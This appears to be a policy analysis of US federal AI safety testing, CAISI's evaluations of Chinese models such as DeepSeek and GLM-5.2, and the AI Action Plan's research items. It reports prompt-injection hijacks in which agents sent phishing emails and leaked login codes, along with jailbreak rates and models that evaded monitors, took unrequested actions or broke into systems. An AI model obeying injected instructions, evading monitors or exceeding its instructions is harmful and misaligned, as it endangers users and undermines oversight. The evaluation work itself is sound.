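System cards are an unreliable guide to federal testing. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its general release, but the table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists no section on CAISI and three on tests by the British institute. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. The June order's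 review should apply to Astra if it applies to any model. Yet the only outside evaluator in the hacking section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is Irregular, a private company. Given the GPT-5.6 case, we cannot conclude that the government skipped Astra, and a classified review might not appear in a public document.

### How the coverage compares with 2024

The clearest gain was in the number of developers with testing agreements, which rose from two at the end of 2024 to at least five by May 2026. The new partners include Google, whose absence had been the largest gap. An agreement does not guarantee that a company submits every important model, and none of the three new partners has published an account of a federal test as detailed as OpenAI's.

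The tests have also come to cover more subjects, mostly within security. The 2024 tests measured what a model could do for a hacker, a biologist or a programmer. The attack on ChatGPT Agent tested what an outsider could do to the user of an AI product, which mattered more as people gave agents access to their accounts. Testing on the older subjects continued as well. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had been evaluating its models' abilities in hacking, chemistry, biology and other areas of national security for more than a year.

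There is still no published federal test of whether an American model will deceive its operators or exceed its instructions. The British institute evaluated GPT-5.6's alignment and how well people can monitor its reasoning, according to the contents of the OpenAI card. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it still did so rarely. GPT-6 Astra behaved better in this respect, but OpenAI found that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. CAISI may have studied such behavior privately, but neither it nor the companies have described any results.

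Testers now also see models at more stages. In 2024 the institute examined two nearly finished models for a limited time before release. By 2025 CAISI was testing prototype safeguards, retesting them after developers made changes, and attacking products already on the market. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that ongoing testing finds more than a single test before launch, and the ChatGPT Agent case supports this.

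### Whether voluntary tests change anything

A company that can refuse a test or ignore the result may make only the changes that suit it. The repairs of 2025 partly answer this concern. OpenAI's own security testing had missed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so they would probably have stayed open for longer without CAISI. The nuclear filter depended on knowledge that Anthropic did not have. But both changes cost little and served the companies' interests. No developer wants strangers to take over its customers' accounts. We have no comparable example of a developer accepting an expensive recommendation, such as postponing a launch for months because of a dangerous ability it could not remove.

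The companies' accounts are also selective. OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs on September 12, 2025, and each had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. Neither company would be likely to include a finding it had rejected.

Britain's experience gives a better idea of how long the benefits of testing last. According to OpenAI, the British institute judged that safeguards against biological misuse became substantially stronger during the work in 2025. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The next year the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, and within six hours its researchers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, The Decoder reported. Outsiders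 therefore have to rely on the company's word that the repair works. Testing one model's biological safeguards evidently does not show how well the next model's hacking safeguards will hold.

Developers can also withdraw voluntary access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together on earlier models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the refusal had worried the British government. After the export controls of June, refusing Washington would be riskier.

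That pressure makes GPT-5.6 the best candidate for a release that federal testing affected. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) interpreted the limited preview as a sign that Washington was starting to treat the most advanced models as products that need government review. But the White House had asked for the delay before CAISI tested the model further, and CAISI's results are not public. Outsiders can see that the review affected the release date, but not whether it led OpenAI to change the model.

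## Do the evaluations of Chinese models count as safety work?

CAISI leaves most reporting on American models to their developers, but it publishes its own results for Chinese models, with scores and test settings. It released five evaluations between September 2025 and July 2026, all of models whose developers had published the weights or were about to.

Three of the five had been published by May 2026, when NIST put the total number of evaluations at more than 40 in its announcement about American developers. Chinese models therefore dominate CAISI's published evaluations, but probably not its testing as a whole. The results on hacking, hijacking and safeguards are safety work by any ordinary definition. The price comparisons are not, and the political tests are harder to classify.

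| Model and publication date | Capability | Hijacking of agents | Harmful requests | Cost | Chinese government narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (Sept. 30, 2025) | Behind the best US models, most of all in hacking and software | 12 times the US rate | 94% compliance under a jailbreak (US: 8%) | A similar US model cost 35% less | 4 times as many as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Dec. 12, 2025) | Slightly better than V3.1 | — | — | — | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
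| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 1, 2026) | About 8 months behind | — | — | Cheaper than a similar US model on 5 of 7 benchmarks | — |
| GLM-5.2 (July 17, 2026) | Similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | No success with public attacks | Mixed | — | — |
| Kimi K3 (July 23, 2026) | Well behind the best US models in hacking | — | Helped with attacks | — | — |

A dash means that CAISI published no result in that evaluation.

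### DeepSeek and its American rivals

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes CAISI's comparison of R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran the models' weights itself, so the results describe the models and not DeepSeek's app.

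The capability gap varied by subject. V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, solved 40 percent of the hacking challenges in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 74 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89 percent and GPT-5 scored 90.

Two of the tests dealt directly with safety. The hijacking test measured how often an agent doing an ordinary task, such as handling a user's email, followed a prompt injection in something it read. Hijacked agents in CAISI's simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The other test combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94 percent of these requests.

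Other researchers found DeepSeek's safeguards weak, including some with no reason to favor American companies. In February 2025, researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecom company, reported deficiencies in R1 and another DeepSeek model in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). A month later, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reported that jailbreaks succeeded up to 100 percent of the time in some categories. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports success rates of 98 to 100 percent against the newer V4 Pro.

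### What "12 times more likely" means for a user

In the hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's summary. Ticong gives absolute rates for one of the tasks behind that average. Agents on DeepSeek's R1 tried to send an attacker the user's two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for agents on American models, a ratio of about nine. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts and the leading American model never did.

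If a company lets an agent read its email and 100 of the messages contain this attack on login codes, the company should expect to lose about 37 codes with R1 and about 4 with an American model. That is a good reason not to give an R1 agent access to important accounts, or at least to make it ask a person before it sends anything.

The 37 percent figure is the share of attacks that succeeded after reaching the R1 agent, not the share of users who would be harmed. If one message in 10,000 contained the attack, an R1 agent would lose one code for about every 27,000 messages it read. Hijacking poses little risk to someone who uses R1 only to edit their own documents and gives it no access to email or the web.

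A 4 percent success rate does not make the American models safe, because an attacker who could make 17 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also adapt. NIST reported that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but that the success rate rose sharply when government testers developed new attacks for that model.

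The ratio also depends on which American models are in the comparison. The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an American model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worst. Attacks on it succeeded 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 5.4 percent for DeepSeek V3.1, 4.8 percent for Kimi K2, 2.0 percent for GPT-5 and 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

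These percentages are not comparable with CAISI's, because the contestants could choose their targets and varied widely in skill. But the ranking suggests that American models are not necessarily more secure than Chinese ones, since V3.1 was almost 11 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 but less vulnerable than Gemini. CAISI's 2025 evaluation included no Google model, perhaps because the center then had agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic. Three CAISI employees co-wrote the contest paper, so the center's staff did help publish results that were awkward for an American company.

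### How far behind the Chinese models are

For V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics into a single measure of ability. It borrowed the method from school testing, where examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

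p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

By this measure V4 Pro was close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was level with American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used tasks that are not public. V4 Pro's scores were uneven in a way that a single number for ability doesn't show. It scored 96 or 97 percent in the mathematics contests, which have public questions, but 44 percent on one of the two benchmarks with private tasks, which involves rewriting software in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78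 percent on that benchmark.

Hartford, who develops uncensored open models, fiercely attacks the 2025 evaluation in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. One of his main complaints is that it used private benchmarks, and he argues that results nobody can reproduce are advocacy and not science. Outsiders do have to trust CAISI on these tests, but keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them, as with the June order's classified benchmark. CAISI described the private benchmarks in general terms, and its mix of public and private ones is a reasonable compromise.

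An estimate of China's lag is useful for safety, although politicians also use it to keep score. The June 2026 order is meant to give defenders a head start, which ends once an open-weight model has the same hacking skills. Officials can use the lag to estimate roughly how long the head start will last. In hacking, the lag may be shorter than eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

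The evaluation of Kimi K3 was useful partly because it came four days before the deadline for publishing the model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23 the British institute and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked the model to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent on a scale of partial progress, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

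In a second test, the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, a small business with poor security had reason to patch its systems before the weights came out.

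### The mixed verdict on GLM-5.2

The GLM-5.2 evaluation is the most thorough of the five on safeguards. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released the model in June 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none worked. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks suited to each model tested. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

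GLM-5.2 refused most direct requests for help with hacking, such as planning sabotage. A jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building a real exploit, without stating any bad intention, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so the scores do not show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

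In the security and safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters and the Chinese models with only the refusals built into their weights. It chose this setup because somebody who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no such filters. The comparison is therefore fair for a company deciding between a Claude subscription and its own copy of GLM. It is weak evidence about whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does, and CAISI noted that Z.ai's own online service might give different results.

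Including an American open-weight model would have helped to separate the two explanations. Hartford makes this point about the 2025 evaluation, asking why it left out models such as Meta's Llama and the French Mistral, but CAISI had included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight. His objection fits the 2026 safeguard tests better, because they compared GLM-5.2 only with closed American models and other Chinese models.

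A good refusal score also means less when a model's weights are open. A user with some skill can alter a downloaded model so that it stops refusing, and CAISI wrote that its safeguard results therefore show only how easy misuse is through prompting alone. Users have no such reason to remove an agent's resistance to hijacking, since they want it to resist as much as the developer does. The improvement CAISI measured in GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is therefore more useful to an honest customer than its improved refusals are to the public.

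### Price and propaganda

NIST announced in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged in cost as well as performance. The cost claim rested on a comparison between V3.1 and GPT-5-mini, a smaller American model that did about as well and cost 35 percent less on average across 13 benchmarks. Comparing the cost of finishing a task is sensible, because a model with a low price per word may use many more words. But a company that runs V3.1 on its own hardware does not pay DeepSeek's prices.

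By May 2026 the result had reversed, though neither cost comparison measured whether a model is safe. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive across all seven. CAISI listed this among its key findings even though it was bad news for American companies, which is some evidence that the staff were not choosing results to please their superiors.

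The test for Chinese government narratives is harder to classify. In 2025 CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims associated with the Communist Party. NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated such claims four times as often as American ones. Ticong gives the rates for V3.1 as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. In English, then, V3.1's rate was about twice the American rate, and the fourfold figure is closer to the difference in Chinese.

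CAISI found a similar split in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On an expanded set of questions, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Slovak think tank CEIAS found a wider effect when it asked models about politically sensitive subjects in other countries. Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

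People who rely on a model for facts have good reason to want to know this. But the administration had told NIST to remove misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risks, and its allies had accused Biden's officials of policing speech. A government that considers political slant a safety problem should test its own country's models for it too. Hartford complains that CAISI never looked for American bias in American models, and on this point he is right. CAISI has published no results on narratives since December 2025, so testing for them may have mattered more to the program's launch than to its later work.

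### The uses officials made of the results

Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the first evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so its results cannot support a conclusion about French or Canadian models. CAISI was more careful and, as MeriTalk noted, described its results as preliminary and disclaimed any endorsement of the models it had included.

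Representative Darin LaHood told Axios for *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) that he hoped the evaluation results would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, proposes that Commerce use test results to decide which Chinese models American companies may not host. It argues that rules backed by evidence would be more likely to survive in court. It also calls for stronger export controls to slow down China's AI developers, an aim that has little to do with whether a particular model is safe to use.

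The former official also recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. Users were downloading R1 throughout those months. The delay looks more like neglect than a propaganda plan, but it shows that political appointees controlled when the public learned about a security problem.

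Chinese commentators have mostly objected to the motives behind American testing. Editors on the business site Huxiu (2026) introduced a translated American report that called for Commerce to assess major Chinese models within 72 hours of their release. They wrote that such "security threats" served to lobby for suppressing China. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) quotes a researcher at a government institute who made a similar charge about claims that Chinese developers copy American models. Neither piece disputes CAISI's measurements. Some Chinese engineers evidently thought R1's safeguards needed work, since Huawei and Zhejiang University built a version that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

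A political motive can affect which compliance rates the public sees, but it does not make a 94 percent rate false, particularly when Chinese researchers have found the same weakness. CAISI has never published an evaluation of an American model as full as its evaluation of GLM-5.2, though far more Americans probably use ChatGPT than GLM-5.2. Readers have to collect results on American models from the comparison columns and from research posts. In one post, NIST reported that GPT-5 had solved three hacking challenges by finding the answers online and that OpenAI's o3 had solved one that way, while no Chinese model in the test had done so. NIST presented this as advice on designing evaluations, not as a finding about OpenAI.

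### What any government would want to test

Chinese open-weight models are a sensible subject for a safety program. AP (2026) described them as gaining ground in the United States, and in November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners found that they were widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track. Their developers publish little about safety. For example, Z.ai reported no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. Other governments had not filled the gap. According to Just Security, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a separate assessment from the British institute. A senator who defended CAISI's reports in June 2026 made a similar case for their value to businesses (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

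The tests of hacking ability, hijacking and safeguards would belong in a safety program under any president, and they resemble the institute's work of 2024. The estimates of how far Chinese models lag would also belong because they help with planning, as would the download figures, which show where a flaw would do the most damage. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, had a tenth of R1's downloads a month after its release, so its faults mattered less. The price comparisons belong in a trade or industry office. The political tests could stay if CAISI also applied them to American models.

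Testing these models is less likely to lead to repairs than testing American ones. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day, but nobody can fix the copies of R1 already on other people's computers. CAISI can warn users and persuade some of them to add protections or choose another model.

The largest gap in the evaluations is hidden behavior. CAISI's mandate specifically mentions backdoors in adversaries' systems, but the center has published no findings on them, and Hartford stresses that the 2025 evaluation contained no evidence of any. The House committee warns in its report that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The security company CrowdStrike, cited by Just Security, found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. This suggests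 what evaluators could look for, and a similar test on American models could reveal triggers that their developers don't know about.

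## Were the AI Action Plan's interpretability and evaluation items carried out?

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), published on July 23, 2025, made interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, a federal research priority. Evaluators who test a model for hidden behavior have to guess what triggers it. Interpretability could let researchers find the trigger inside the model instead, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a frontier model. The plan also covered model testing and a safeguard against biological weapons.

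Agencies have produced the most results on the items they were already working on when the plan came out. There is a new research program on how models work, but it had no projects under way at the end of August 2026. It is unclear whether anyone has acted on several of the smaller items.

### What the White House asked for

*Trump's Plan for AI*, a recap by the Georgetown University research center CSET, identifies the three officials who wrote the plan: Kratsios; David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also serving as national security adviser. In the plan, under a heading about "breakthroughs", they wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood".

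The AI Action Plan explains why interpretability matters for defense. Specialists know in general how a language model works, but they often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. That makes its behavior hard to predict, and an unpredictable system is hard to use "where lives are at stake".

Suppose an army wants a model to pick out military trucks in drone pictures, and the model is right 99 times out of 100 in tests. It may have learned what trucks look like, or only that the trucks in the test pictures usually stood on dirt roads, and the score would be the same either way. A model that relies on dirt roads will fail in a city, and an enemy who notices this can avoid detection by parking on asphalt. If researchers could see which features the model used, they could find the problem before anyone depended on the model.

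The purpose was therefore to let the armed forces use AI more, which some people who worry about AI safety would consider dangerous in itself. But a method that shows why a model mistook a bus for a truck might also show why a civilian AI agent ignored an instruction. The military purpose affects which problems get funded first, and perhaps who sees the results.

The officials recommended three actions on this subject:

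- a technology program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF);
- priority for the same subjects in the government's next national plan for AI research;
- a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security flaws, transparency and other qualities.

The program would cover interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal processes produce its outputs. AI control is research on ways to keep a system acting as its operators intend and to let them correct it when it does not. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail.

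The AI Action Plan covered an "evaluations ecosystem" under a separate heading. NIST would publish guidelines to help federal agencies test the AI systems they use. Agencies and researchers would meet under CAISI at least twice a year to compare methods. The Energy Department and NSF would pay for testbeds, where AI systems could be tried in realistic conditions in fields such as farming, transport and health care. Government scientists would also work on the science of measuring models, partly through NIST's consortium of outside organizations. In the item closest to regulation, the plan suggested that regulators "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI.

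The items on weapons come near the end of the plan. CAISI would test frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The AI Action Plan says American models should be tested because they "are likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders.

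Most of the items name the agencies that should act, though the rule on synthetic DNA does not. None has a budget, and only the meetings have a timetable. CSET cautioned that the plan's main proposals were "just that — proposals", limited to what federal agencies can do with their existing tools. Trump signed three executive orders on the day of publication to carry out parts of the plan, covering data center permits, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in models the government buys. He signed none on interpretability, evaluation or biosecurity, so these items depended on agencies finding the staff and money themselves.

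### AI Forge

DARPA took up its item about six months later, in January 2026, when it brought together eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. In early June, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, a program in which universities would work on those problems with access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power. NSF said that there were 15 problems and that the program would revisit them every six months.

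DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams, sets out the challenges and cites the Action Plan's sentence on the DARPA program as its basis. AI Forge is a new program, not an older one renamed, and it is the clearest case of an agency acting because the plan recommended it.

DARPA argues that this research needs public money because companies neglect work that brings no quick commercial return. Military systems may act faster than people can supervise them, and they must connect to old equipment and pass strict certification. The argument is only partly convincing, since a company that sells AI agents has good commercial reasons to find out why they misbehave. A better reason for public funding is that companies can keep their findings to themselves, while university researchers who would publish them often lack access to the largest models. AI Forge could help with that.

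Five of the challenges concern interpretability. The first is to distinguish cause from correlation. A pattern inside a model may be active whenever the model gives a certain answer, but it could be a side effect. Researchers can test whether the pattern causes the answer by suppressing it and seeing whether the answer changes. DARPA wants methods of this kind that work on large models and predict how a model will behave under stress, rather than only explaining its decisions afterwards.

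Two more challenges concern agents. One is to explain why an agent took a series of actions, including how it formed its goals, made plans and used its tools. The other is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after many steps, without access to the model's internals. DARPA published the list a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both challenges fit that incident well, because an investigator would want to know when the agents began to treat a break-in as part of their task and whether something they had encountered earlier led them to do so.

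The fourth challenge is to automate explanations, because experts cannot examine every model by hand. DARPA warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives", which would be worse than no explanation if they made people trust a faulty system. So it also asks for continuous checks on the explanations. The last challenge is to judge the work of AI systems that know more science than their human evaluators. This is about measurement and would have fitted better under evaluation.

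DARPA's guide also treats misalignment, where a system's learned goals diverge from what its operators want, as a danger in its own right, unlike Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI. The guide comes from a program run by the Defense Department with CAISI's help, so it is evidence that the Trump administration had not dropped loss of control from its agenda. But the program treats misalignment as a research subject, and a university project does not examine a model that a company is about to release.

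### From a call for ideas to paid research

The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the forum through which universities apply. GovSignals, which operates the forum's website, says in *About AI Forge* that each university may submit one five-page proposal per round, on one challenge. A governing council picks teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Each winning project lasts twelve months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

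In the first round, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead but not computing power. That is enough to fund a professor, a few researchers and some students for a year. Matthew Marge, the DARPA manager in charge, had earlier described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more in a letter reprinted in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

Universities were interested. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first call for information, and in late August the forum's site listed 129 participating institutions, including MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. The site listed no active projects or published results. In October, DARPA still wrote on the program's web page, also called *AI Forge*, that it "will establish a forum", but this wording was probably out of date, since the forum already had members and rules. DARPA may have made its first awards in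 the autumn, but even a project that began in September 2026 would not finish until September 2027, more than two years after the Action Plan.

DARPA's page gives no total budget for the program. If DARPA funded one project for each of the 15 challenges at the maximum price, the first round would cost $22.5 million, excluding computing costs. That would be more than twice what the AI Safety Institute received for fiscal year 2024, but nothing suggests that DARPA has promised that many awards. NSF has announced larger sums for other parts of the plan. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a January hearing, lists up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can run remotely with AI and $75 million for open AI models for science. Both sums are for using AI rather than finding out why it fails.

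Some of the rules will make the money less effective. A university with several strong interpretability groups gets one entry, the same as a university with none. Only citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, although other foreign researchers can take part with approval. The national laboratories, which have both AI specialists and secure facilities, cannot take part at all.

DARPA expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, so a hospital or a foreign university could use a method that the Pentagon paid for. This is an advantage over the June order's review of new models, which uses a classified benchmark.

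### The missing research plan

The second research item depended on an update to the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the White House had started before the Action Plan. The last update was in 2023, under Biden. On April 29, 2025, officials asked the public how to rewrite the plan, and had collected the answers by June. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), from the office that coordinates federal computing research, says the new plan will cover the next three to five years. When the House Science Committee reviewed progress in January 2026, it could report only the request for comments. No published plan is known.

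In September 2025 Kratsios and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, sent agencies a memo on research priorities, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The memo's AI subjects included "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and their resistance to attack. The memo did not provide money, but a request from the budget director has some influence on agencies preparing their next budgets.

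Kratsios had complained only two months earlier that NIST had lost its way with "x-risk evals". That complaint is compatible with the memo, because he objected to government staff testing models for catastrophic dangers, while the memo was about the science that would let others build better tests. The memo suggests that he considered the behavior of AI models a serious research problem even when he wanted companies to do the testing.

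### Which items have something to show

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, found progress by August 27, 2026 on a majority of the 103 recommendations it counted, even though it required public proof. GovCIO's *One Year Later* likewise reported that several had become working programs. But "progress" can mean a first meeting, and the overall result is weak evidence about the dozen or so recommendations that concern safety, since many of the others are about power lines, job training and exports.

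Kelley (2026) reported on July 27 in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST had launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade how well models perform in selected areas. As with CAISI's private benchmarks, developers can't train on the answers, so the platform is a useful step for measurement. Whether it also helps safety depends on which areas NIST selects. A buyer can use a grade for translating documents or reading X-rays to judge a model's quality, but can learn little from it about misuse or loss of control.

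The table sets out what is known about each item.

| What was due | Responsible | State by December 2026 | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research program on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, CAISI, NSF | Forum set up; no active projects in late August | Up to $1.5 million per first-round project | GovSignals |
| Priority in the national AI research plan | White House science office | Comments collected in 2025; no published plan known | — | NITRD |
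| Hackathon to test AI systems | Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, NSF | Unconfirmed | — | — |
| Guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | Unconfirmed | — | — |
| Science of measuring models | NIST, Energy Department, NSF | NIST platform launched in July 2026 | — | Kelley |
| Evaluation meetings twice a year | CAISI | Unconfirmed | — | — |
| Testbeds in realistic settings | Energy Department, NSF | Unconfirmed | — | — |
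| Measurement work in NIST's AI Consortium | Commerce Department | New name and six task groups in May 2026 | — | The National |
| Tests of frontier models for national security risks | CAISI | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Part of CAISI's budget | NIST |
| Tests of adversaries' models | CAISI | Five published; no findings on backdoors | Part of CAISI's budget | CAISI |
| Screening of DNA orders by federally funded laboratories | Not specified | Unconfirmed; a House committee passed a bill on standards | — | House Science Committee |
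| Data sharing between DNA suppliers | White House science office | Unconfirmed | — | — |

"Unconfirmed" means that the agencies may or may not have acted. A dash under "Money" means that the sum is equally uncertain.

The items with the best evidence of delivery mostly continued earlier work. The institute was testing American frontier models in 2024, and Lutnick had given CAISI the job of testing foreign ones seven weeks before the plan appeared. The consortium also existed under Biden. The plan may have protected this work by giving it the president's approval when CAISI's staff could not be sure of their future, but it would be wrong to credit the plan with creating the 40 evaluations. Among the items with firm evidence of delivery, only AI Forge and NIST's platform look like additions.

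The idea of a federal body for AI evaluation also predated this administration. The House Science Committee noted that it had passed a bill in 2024 to authorize a similar center, and that a task force led by a Republican and a Democrat had recommended better AI evaluations that December. This earlier support from both parties makes the evaluation items easier for a later government to keep. It also weakens the claim that they were a concession to people worried about safety.

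Some programs resemble the items missing from the table but don't match them. Breaking Defense compared the proposed hackathon to "Hack the Pentagon", a competition that invites outsiders to attack military systems and report what they find. DARPA's CLARA program includes hackathons, but according to Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, these check how well different research teams' systems perform and work together. They are not open invitations to test AI models for flaws. Similarly, NSF's remotely run laboratories use AI to do experiments in chemistry or biology, while a testbed would test the AI itself.

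The guidelines for agencies may be the most important of the unconfirmed items. CAISI can test a new frontier model's hacking ability, but it cannot check every system that a federal department uses to sort benefit claims or summarize medical records. Department staff know what a harmful mistake would look like in their work but usually don't know how to test for it, so without guidance they have to trust the vendor's figures.

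### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Unlike the rest, the biosecurity items would work even if nobody managed to make an AI model safe. Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it to order. A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Someone who gets a pathogen's design from an AI model would still need the physical material, so a supplier that screens has a chance to stop them.

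This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can enforce safeguards on downloaded copies. DNA screening does not depend on which model the customer used, or whether they used one. A supplier may still miss a dangerous sequence that someone has disguised or newly designed, and AI may make such sequences easier to create.

The White House wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and to create a way to enforce the rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Biden's 2023 order had already told funding agencies to require screened suppliers, but it let suppliers vouch for themselves. On paper, the Trump administration proposed a stricter version of a Biden policy, which suggests that it didn't reject everything in that order.

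Of these items, a condition on research grants comes closest to a legal duty. It would bind universities and other recipients of federal money but not AI developers, and a private buyer could still use a supplier that does not screen. The proposed data sharing would help suppliers recognize a suspicious customer who has already tried other suppliers.

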